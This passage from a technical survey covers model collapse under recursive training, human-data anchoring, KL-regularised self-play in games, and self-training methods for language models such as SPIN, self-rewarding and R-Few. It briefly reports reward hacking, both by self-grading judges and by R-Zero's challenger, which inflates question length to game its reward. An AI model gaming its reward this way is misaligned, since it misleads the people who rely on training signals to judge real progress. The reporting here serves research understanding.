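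For h = 0.1 and n = 100, this is 0.099/0.109, or 0.91. In fact the model's mean moves, and a mixture of human and model samples centred on different points is wider than either part. Including this effect raises the settled variance to 0.95 on average. The remaining shortfall of 0.05 equals the average squared error of the mean. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves the same relation for data that accumulates.

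| Share of human samples | Settled variance if the mean is fixed | Settled variance if the mean moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few human samples, which restore some variance every round and pull the mean back toward the human mean.

### Replacing human data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles split into 64-token blocks. Each generation then wrote a continuation of every block, and the next generation trained on those continuations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on human text. With no original data in later generations, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance degraded only slightly,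 although those models also trained for ten passes instead of five.

Over the generations, the models produced more of the text that was most likely under the first model, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. The later models had therefore lost variety and added errors of their own.

New text usually adds to old text rather than replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by repeatedly pretraining small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the loss on held-out stories rose at every model size. When the output was added to the earlier data, the loss stayed the same or fell. The models with accumulated data trained on more text, so the researchers also tested datasets of the same size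 that contained only generated text. The loss still rose, but more slowly.

Their analysis of linear regression explains the difference. With replacement, every round adds about the same error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only about 1/i of the data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks like 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded. With large but fully generated datasets, the contributions shrink only like 1/i, so their sum grows slowly but without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the contrast for linear regression by showing that, with probability 1, the error diverges under replacement and accumulation prevents this.

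A bounded error can still be large enough to matter. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with face images, accumulation kept major variations such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

The language experiment used stories from TinyStories as its real data, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories. The experiment is therefore good evidence that keeping the original data prevents collapse, but it provides no evidence that people have to write that data.

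### How much human data is enough

The theoretical results seem to disagree about how much human data a loop needs, largely because they make different assumptions and set different standards.

Turgeman and Tirer study a Gaussian refitted to a growing pool in which nobody can tell human samples from generated ones. If h_t is the human share of the batch added in round t, n_t is the size of that batch, and N_{t+1} is the size of the pool afterwards, the fitted distribution approaches the true one if and only if

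$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Any fixed human share above zero meets this condition. With equal batches, a share that falls as slowly as 1/ln t also meets it, but one that falls like 1/√t doesn't. If no new human data arrives after the first round, the mean squared error of the fitted mean never vanishes and never exceeds twice its initial value.

An estimate that eventually converges to the truth can still need an impractical amount of data. When people write more than half of each new batch, the error shrinks at the normal rate, so halving the mean squared error takes about twice as much data. With a 10% human share it takes 32 times as much, and with a 1% share about 10¹⁵ times. Convergence slows because early errors enter the pool and generated samples keep repeating them. In a simulation that began with 20 human samples, a pool of a million samples with a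 10% human share estimated the mean about as well as 100 human samples would have.

Turgeman and Tirer found similar behaviour when they repeatedly trained an image generator. Image quality improved on its initial level with any share of human data, but more slowly when the share was smaller. At small shares, it eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

According to Turgeman and Tirer's summary, Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2024 that retraining on a mixture of real and generated data is stable if the first model is close enough to the real distribution and the share of real data is large enough. The result is local, so it does not cover a first model that is far from that distribution.

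On the other side, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that even a small share of synthetic data significantly degrades performance in some settings. The best-known argument of this kind is Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues' *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), which finds that, in regression, a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

This is compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's result if the synthetic data comes from a source that never improves. Suppose 1% of a dataset comes from a fixed generator whose mean is wrong by half a standard deviation. The estimated mean will be off by about 0.005 standard deviations however large the dataset grows. An estimate from human data alone reaches that accuracy at 40,000 samples and keeps improving with more. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the generator is refitted every round, so new human samples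 gradually correct it.

Adding a small share of synthetic data can therefore give worse results than using only human data, even though a small share of human data is enough to prevent collapse. Someone running a self-training loop usually cares more about preventing collapse, since all-human data isn't available at the same scale.

### Models that train on one another

Public text comes from many models, and each may learn from the others. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats the models as nodes in a network. Each model trains on its own real data and a weighted mixture of the models' outputs. A disturbance in one model can travel around a loop of models and return larger or smaller. The paper's stability guarantee requires it to return smaller from every loop. If one model in a loop of two multiplies a disturbance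 by 0.9 and the other multiplies it by 1.2, it returns 8% larger, and the guarantee fails even though the first model reduces the disturbance.

Training on each other's output also makes the models more alike. Suppose four models have different human data, and each trains half on its own data and half on an equal mixture of all four models' output. Under idealised conditions, the variance between the models' average outputs falls to a quarter of the variance between their human datasets. Experiments with four image generators broadly matched this result, and the models became alike faster when they were more densely connected. Wei and colleagues didn't test text.

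Differences between models can be useful while they last. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round they pooled the models' continuations and divided them among the models again. The single model did best over the first few rounds because it had the most data. Over ten rounds, four models had the lowest average perplexity, and the best number of models was still rising at round twenty. Hodel and West hypothesize that dissimilar models correct one another's errors. Adding 10% fresh human text each round also helped, but they report that this mattered less than the number of models.

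### What a model's own text can preserve

Marek and colleagues' replay worked without human text, but Shumailov and colleagues' loop collapsed without it. An important difference is that a single frozen model wrote the text in the main replay experiment, so copying errors entered only once. In the loop that collapsed, each generation learned from the previous one's text, so the errors compounded.

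Text from a frozen model works much like a slightly damaged copy of the original data. In the Gaussian example with n = 100, a model fitted to human samples keeps 99% of the variance on average, and a new model fitted to that model's samples keeps 98%. After 100 rounds, the figure is still 98% if every later round samples from the frozen first model, but it falls to 37% if each round samples from the latest model.

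Replaying text from a recently updated model is an intermediate case. When Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four tasks in sequence, they froze a new copy of it before each task and sampled the earlier tasks from that copy. Forgetting disappeared, but the experiment repeated this copying only a few times on simple tasks, so it is weak evidence about hundreds of rounds. Shen and colleagues' buffer avoids repeated copying because it stores the original correct responses.

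Training only on text replayed from an old model can at best reproduce that model, because the loss, the forward KL from the old model, is smallest when the new model equals the old one. If the old model never used a certain word or never learned a certain proof technique, drawing more samples won't supply it. If it described a historical event wrongly, replay will preserve the mistake. Human text can supply what is missing and correct what is wrong, but it also brings back human mistakes, as it did when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training.

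Whether people must write the anchoring data depends on the kind of drift. Generated text seems to be enough to limit forgetting of skills that the model still has, at least in small models. Restoring variety that the model has already lost requires data from outside the current model, though an earlier checkpoint could supply it. Language drift is judged against human usage, so an early model's text is a good substitute for human-written text only to the extent that the model learned that usage correctly.

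### A verifier in place of human data

Filtering can bring in outside information without new human text. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and a random 10% of the wrong ones. About 94% of the accepted answers are correct. If the next model reproduces that distribution and the verifier filters its answers again, the figure rises to 99%. Filtering thus reduces errors that compound in an unfiltered loop, as long as the verifier's mistakes are random and not tied to particular wrong answers.

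Riis proves a related result for his simple models of a shared text collection. If publication reflects only what the generators tend to write, the collection settles into text that a model with a short memory could have produced, and looking further ahead no longer helps predict it. If publication rewards correctness or quality that short-memory models can't achieve, the longer-range structure survives. The theorem covers gradual preferences, not strict accept-or-reject rules, and real language models are far more complicated than these models.

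Selection preserves only the qualities it selects for. If 1% of correct solutions use an unusual method and the filter keeps 100 correct solutions at random, there is a 37% chance that the method disappears from the kept set. A verifier that checks answers wouldn't detect the loss. Riis adds that publishing only successes removes the failed attempts and intermediate steps that a learner may need for debugging or searching for a proof. In open-ended writing, where no program can check quality, selection may just reinforce what editors and readers already favour.

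Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describes drift that filtering for correctness didn't stop. Masked diffusion models fill in several tokens at once, predicting each independently. A model that has learned "New York" and "Los Angeles" might therefore write "New Angeles", so its samples don't match its own distribution even if training is perfect. Han repeatedly trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, on its own answers to school arithmetic problems. After four rounds, the average position of the first "end of answer" token had moved from 199 to 47, while text continued after it.

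The end token also moved far toward the start when Han kept only correct answers, even when half the training set was what the paper calls real data. These results used a random order for filling in tokens. With the order developers normally use, answers became more alike, and filtering did prevent the fall in accuracy. The cause is specific to models that generate tokens in parallel, but the results show that training on correct answers, or on a large share of good data, doesn't always prevent steady drift in other respects.

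A verifier also depends on people, who wrote the answer keys and the tests that programs must pass. Human knowledge still anchors a training loop that uses a verifier, but as a standard for judging answers, so it does little to anchor how the answers read.

### Finding text that no model wrote

A laboratory can label the output of its own training loop and keep it separate from human demonstrations. Text from the web is harder to separate because, as Turgeman and Tirer point out, reliably detecting generated text remains an open problem. In their analysis, removing the generated samples improves accuracy only by a bounded factor when people write most of each new batch. If models write most of it, the benefit keeps growing with the size of the pool, and it reached a factor of about 1,000 in the simulation with a million samples.

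Shumailov and colleagues conclude that records of genuine human interactions with AI systems will become increasingly valuable. Using such records to anchor a model's language still requires care, because they normally contain the model's replies as well as the person's messages, and people may paste generated text into their messages.

Text archived before language models came into wide use avoids most of this contamination. It can anchor grammar, word meanings and much general knowledge, and developers can reuse it in every round. But it contains nothing about later events.

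## Self-play held close to human data in games and language

Game-playing programs trained on their own output long before language models did. In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but its successor AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go and chess without using any. AlphaZero's training did not keep it close to human play, and people still find many of its moves hard to understand. In other games, agents trained this way did badly when they had to play with people.

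### Why self-play suffices in Go but not in Diplomacy

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, some strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, and well-designed self-play converges to it. An agent that plays this strategy won't lose on average to people, even if it knows nothing about how they play.

In Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. A player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win, which is almost impossible without help. One unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. All players reveal their orders at once, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so cooperation depends on shared expectations.

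Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. People choose left 90% of the time. An agent trained from scratch against itself may settle on right. It then scores 1 with copies of itself but averages 0.1 with people, and more self-play won't correct this.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned to play Diplomacy without any human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, averaging 87% over 26 games (78% after a correction for luck). In the seven-player game, one copy of an agent played against six copies of another, so equally good agents would score 14.3%. DORA scored 11.0% against copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, while SearchBot scored only 1.1% against copies of DORA.

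Two DORA agents trained from different random seeds also did badly in games with each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. They had learned by the same method, so they probably did badly because each run had developed its own conventions.

### Search with a penalty for unusual moves

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced piKL, which applies a KL penalty while the agent is choosing a move. Player i maximises

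$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where u is the expected score, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and τ is the *anchor policy*, a network trained to imitate human games. The coefficient λ does the job of β in language model training. The difference is that a move's value depends on what the other players do, so the program has to work out all their policies together. On each turn, it works like this:

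1. The imitation network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. A second network estimates the score each player would get from the resulting positions.
3. The program simulates the turn many times. After each simulation, every player's policy shifts toward actions that would have scored well against the others, while the penalty pulls it toward the anchor.
4. The agent samples its action from the average of its simulated policies.

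As the simulations continue, each policy approaches τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), rescaled to sum to 1, where Q(a) is the average score of action a against the other players. This is the same closed-form optimum as in language model training.

In the left–right game, two players under a strong enough penalty always settle on the human convention, left. At λ = 0.3, they choose it 99.6% of the time. At λ = 0.1, they could also settle on right, choosing it 99.96% of the time, because the gain from matching each other outweighs the penalty.

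In Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it beat unpenalised search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. A weak penalty therefore improved play, at least against opponents that imitated people.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search, which approximates optimisation with a KL penalty toward the network that suggests moves. The setting c_puct controls the penalty's strength. The table shows how often the program's top choice matched the human move. The chess network was trained on games between players rated 1900 to 1999, and the Go network on professional games.

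| c_puct | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network, no search | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the program stronger and more like a human player, probably because good players plan ahead and a network trained only to imitate their moves reproduces that planning imperfectly. A reference model trained on human data can therefore be weaker than the people who produced the data, and a policy that moves away from the model may be moving closer to those people.

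### Diplodocus and its human opponents

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also used the penalty during self-play training, keeping the same human-imitating anchor throughout. In the simulations, they drew each player's λ at random from a set of values, so some players stuck closely to human habits and others mostly pursued a higher score.

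Their agent, Diplodocus, chooses its own moves with a much smaller λ, usually 0.0001. Suppose the anchor gives a move a probability of 1%, but the move would raise the agent's expected score by 5 percentage points over the usual move. Its probability rises only to 1.6% at λ = 0.1 but to 60% at λ = 0.01, and at λ = 0.0001 the agent is practically certain to choose it. The human data therefore mainly affects how Diplodocus expects others to play, and constrains its own moves very little.

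The researchers tested four agents in 50 games each, with one agent and six people in every game. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that each game included an AI agent but not which player it was. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by result to discourage collusion.

Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different sets of λ values, took part. The other agents were DORA and BRBot. BRBot had learned the best response to the imitation network. The ranks below are by Elo rating among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

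| Agent | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be. Bakhtin and colleagues also warn that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Diplodocus had a clearer lead over BRBot against a mixed group of AI agents, where its two versions scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

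Starting self-play from human-trained networks was not enough to keep an agent close to human play. Without a reference-model penalty, the agent became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Diplodocus-High, which had the penalty, improved its score while still predicting human moves accurately.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies piKL to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another limited hints. The method repeatedly trains a new model on the moves found by search, but the anchor is always the original model trained to imitate human players. This avoids the gradual drift that can occur when the reference model is reset.

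### Human replays in AlphaStar

Self-play should in principle be enough for StarCraft II, a video game of building and combat, because it is a two-player zero-sum game like Go. But an agent has about 10²⁶ choices at each step and takes thousands of steps in a game, so one that has learned to fight with ground units will almost never discover by chance how to build air units and use them well.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how DeepMind's AlphaStar used human games to solve this problem. They first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then started reinforcement learning from this imitation policy, with a KL penalty for diverging from it. They also sampled strategies from human games, such as the first 20 units and buildings a player made, and sometimes rewarded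 the agent for following them.

They tested these uses of human data in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. Each of the last two rows adds one use to the row above it.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| KL penalty added | 1,400 |
| Rewards for human strategies added | 1,540 |

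Without the penalty, reinforcement learning improved only slightly on imitation. Adding the penalty raised the agent's rating by 380 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 90% of games against the unpenalised version. Vinyals and colleagues used the penalty to keep the agent exploring a variety of human strategies, so in this case it helped the agent find better play.

AlphaStar surpassed the level of the players it imitated despite the penalty. The imitation policy ranked above 84% of human players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8%. Training also used opponents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and periodically reset those opponents' weights to the imitation policy. This returns the policy to its human starting point, which is the reverse of a reference reset.

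### Self-play against a fixed set of answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which applies a similar idea to language models. In each round, the model writes a response to every prompt in a supervised dataset. A loss like DPO's then trains it to prefer the dataset's response over the one it wrote, with the previous round's model as the reference.

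The human responses are always the preferred ones, so SPIN's target is the human distribution. Let p be the distribution of human responses and π_t the model at the start of a round. Suppose one of two responses, a and b, came from a person and the other from the model. The odds that the person wrote a are

$$\frac{p(a)\,\pi_t(b)}{p(b)\,\pi_t(a)}$$

The loss is lowest when the preference odds implied by the new model match these odds for every pair. Solving for the new model gives

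$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The model stops changing only when π_t equals p. Human and model responses then have the same distribution, so the preferred responses can't be distinguished from the rejected ones.

This target also limits how accurate the model can become. Suppose people answer a question correctly 70% of the time and the model already does so 90% of the time. At β = 1, one round of SPIN lowers the model's accuracy to 70%. At β = 2, successive rounds lower it to 82%, 77% and 73%, approaching 70%. Below β = 0.5, training to the exact optimum would overshoot the target and leave the model further from it after each round, though real training normally stops well before the optimum.

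In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the first round of SPIN did about as well as DPO with 62,000 new preference pairs, and the second round did better on most benchmarks. The preferred responses came from UltraChat200k, a set of conversations generated by an OpenAI model, so in practice SPIN could at best match that model's distribution. The results show that SPIN can use a fixed dataset well, but they don't show that the dataset has to be written by people.

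SPIN shows that drift can stay limited even when the reference model changes every round, because the preferred responses stay the same and training keeps moving the model toward them.

### When the model also chooses the preferred answer

Self-rewarding training removes that fixed side. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write several responses to each prompt and grade them itself, then trained it with DPO on the resulting preferences. After three rounds, Llama 2 70B had become better at following instructions and at grading. It also scored above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark judged by another language model.

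The training focused on answers, so the model's grading could improve more slowly than its answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, has the model also grade its own grading, and trains it on both answering and grading. The method also corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. But the same model writes the answers, grades them and grades the grading, so a mistaken belief can affect all three.

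*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which a response's reward is its log probability under the model at the start of the round. That model is also the reference. Putting this reward into the closed-form optimum gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises the previous distribution to a power and rescales it, so probable answers become more probable. With a fixed reward, resetting the reference each round adds 1/β to the optimisation strength, whereas here it multiplies the cumulative exponent by 1 + 1/β, so the exponent grows exponentially.

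Keeping the original model as the reference can stop this growth. Suppose the model starts by giving answer A with a probability of 60% and answer B with 40%, and β is 2:

| Round | Probability of A, previous model as reference | Probability of A, original model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 71% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 68% |
| 5 | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 69% |

The moving reference produces a better model if A is correct, but makes the model almost certain of a mistake if A is wrong. The original reference limits the effect in both cases, but in this setup only when β is above 1. With a smaller β, the model's own reward eventually outweighs the penalty.

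### R-Few step by step

Self-play systems for reasoning let the model write the questions as well. R-Few, the challenger–solver loop that Yu and colleagues anchored with a small pool of the 232,000 examples in WebInstruct, builds on R-Zero, which uses no outside data. One cycle works like this:

1. The program puts between zero and five examples from the pool into the challenger's prompt, choosing the number at random. With zero, the challenger works as it does in R-Zero.
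2. The challenger writes a question, and the solver answers it eight times.
3. The challenger's reward is 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the solver's success rate, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. A question the solver gets right four times out of eight earns 1, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.25.
4. After five challenger updates, the program combines the new questions with the human examples and keeps those with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7. With eight attempts, this means three, four or five successes.
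5. The solver trains on the selected questions for ten updates, with extra weight on the human examples. For generated questions, its own majority answer serves as the answer key.

The challenger also starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning to teach it the required format. Yu and colleagues describe another term that measures how similar a question is to the human examples, but their reward formula and algorithm omit it, so it isn't clear whether they used it.

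The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. The two columns are for Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Outside data | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | None; running code checks the answers | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | A large collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
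| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

At 8 billion parameters, R-Few with 5% of the data slightly outscored General-Reasoner, which trained on all of it. That lead comes from one benchmark, AMC, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. Without AMC, General-Reasoner would be ahead 54.9 to 54.8. Excluding AMC only reduces R-Few's lead over R-Zero from 3.0 points to about 2.2.

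### How the questions changed during training

The clearest evidence about drift comes from the questions. Yu and colleagues measured their diversity by counting the distinct two-word sequences in them. Under R-Zero, this score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct sequences. Under R-Few, both diversity and length stayed stable.

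The questions became harder for a fixed model under both methods. Yu and colleagues attribute much of R-Zero's increase in difficulty to longer questions, which they see as reward hacking. This is plausible, because a long, confusing question can bring the solver's success rate down to 50% without requiring better reasoning, but they didn't test it by comparing questions of equal length.

Human examples from one field usually helped the model most on test questions in that field, and mathematics examples helped across the widest range of fields. A developer could therefore use a small pool of human examples both to stabilise self-training and to steer it toward chosen subjects.

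### How much came from the human examples

Yu and colleagues removed other parts of R-Few one at a time. These are the average scores of the 8-billion-parameter model on the mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R-Few, 5% | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Without training the challenger | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| Without the challenger's warm-up | 69.1 | 37.9 |
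| Without selecting questions by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |
| R-Zero | 67.6 | 36.3 |

None of the ablations removes the human examples from the challenger's prompts or from the solver's training. Leaving the challenger untrained lowered the mathematics score almost to R-Zero's, so the examples evidently help little without the rest of the method. For this ablation, the paper reports drops of 1.9 and 1.0 points in the text but 3.0 and 1.5 in the table. A better test of the human examples would replace them with generated ones and keep the rest of R-Few the same.

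Besides human examples, R-Few uses a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 on both the challenger and the solver. R-Zero ran on the same training infrastructure, so it probably lost diversity despite a similar penalty. This would not be surprising, since with rewards between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 0.01 lets the optimal policy diverge from its reference by up to 100 nats. R-Few is therefore better evidence that human examples can help when added to a weak penalty than that they can replace a strong one.

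SPICE's results suggest that documents can serve as the anchor in place of questions and answers. Its challenger writes questions based on documents, and the answer key comes from the document instead of the solver's majority vote, so the solver can't earn a reward just for agreeing with its own mistakes. SPICE scored 51.4 to R-Few's 50.7 at 4 billion parameters, but scored lower than R-Few at 8 billion. Yu and colleagues copied SPICE's scores from its own report without rerunning it, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

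### Preserving variety without human answers

Zhou and colleagues reversed the diversity loss from majority voting with a method called EVOL-RL. It uses existing benchmark problems without their answers, so its questions don't drift. Responses that agree with the majority get a reward between 0.5 and 1, while valid responses that disagree get between −1 and −0.5. The exact reward within each range depends on how novel the response's reasoning is, as measured by an embedding model, which represents texts as vectors.

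A novel minority answer still gets less reward than any majority answer, so rewarding novelty can't directly overturn the vote. It does make the update less likely to eliminate an alternative that could win later. An entropy bonus and a higher upper clipping limit also help preserve variety.

When the model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, ordinary majority voting damaged its performance on the following year's problems. EVOL-RL improved it:

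| Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2025 | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority voting (TTRL) | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

Zhou and colleagues also compared EVOL-RL with newer methods that need no answer key, including ECHO, from 2026. They trained each on 500 competition problems and tested it on AIME 2024. ECHO's pass@16 was 30.6%, slightly below the untrained model's 32.4%, while EVOL-RL reached 43.2%. Removing the novelty reward lowered EVOL-RL's score to 27.0%. But when they trained on the AIME problems instead, removing the higher clipping limit hurt performance more than removing the novelty reward.

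The extra variety seems to include different ways of solving a problem. Another language model compared pairs of correct solutions and judged that 22.2% used different approaches after training, up from 11.1% before, though these figures come from only 51 and 25 pairs. Among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct response barely changed under EVOL-RL, from 50.1% at the start to 50.9% at step 180. With ordinary majority voting, that share fell.

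The results for EVOL-RL and R-Few aren't directly comparable. Both papers report AMC scores for the same untrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but one gives 38.7 and the other 61.5, so the test setups must have differed.

EVOL-RL preserves variety without keeping the model's writing close to where it started. Between steps 40 and 105, the model's average response grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens, while responses under ordinary majority voting became slightly shorter. The runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001. The longer reasoning may well have helped the model solve problems, but neither the novelty reward nor the majority vote measures whether a person could follow it.
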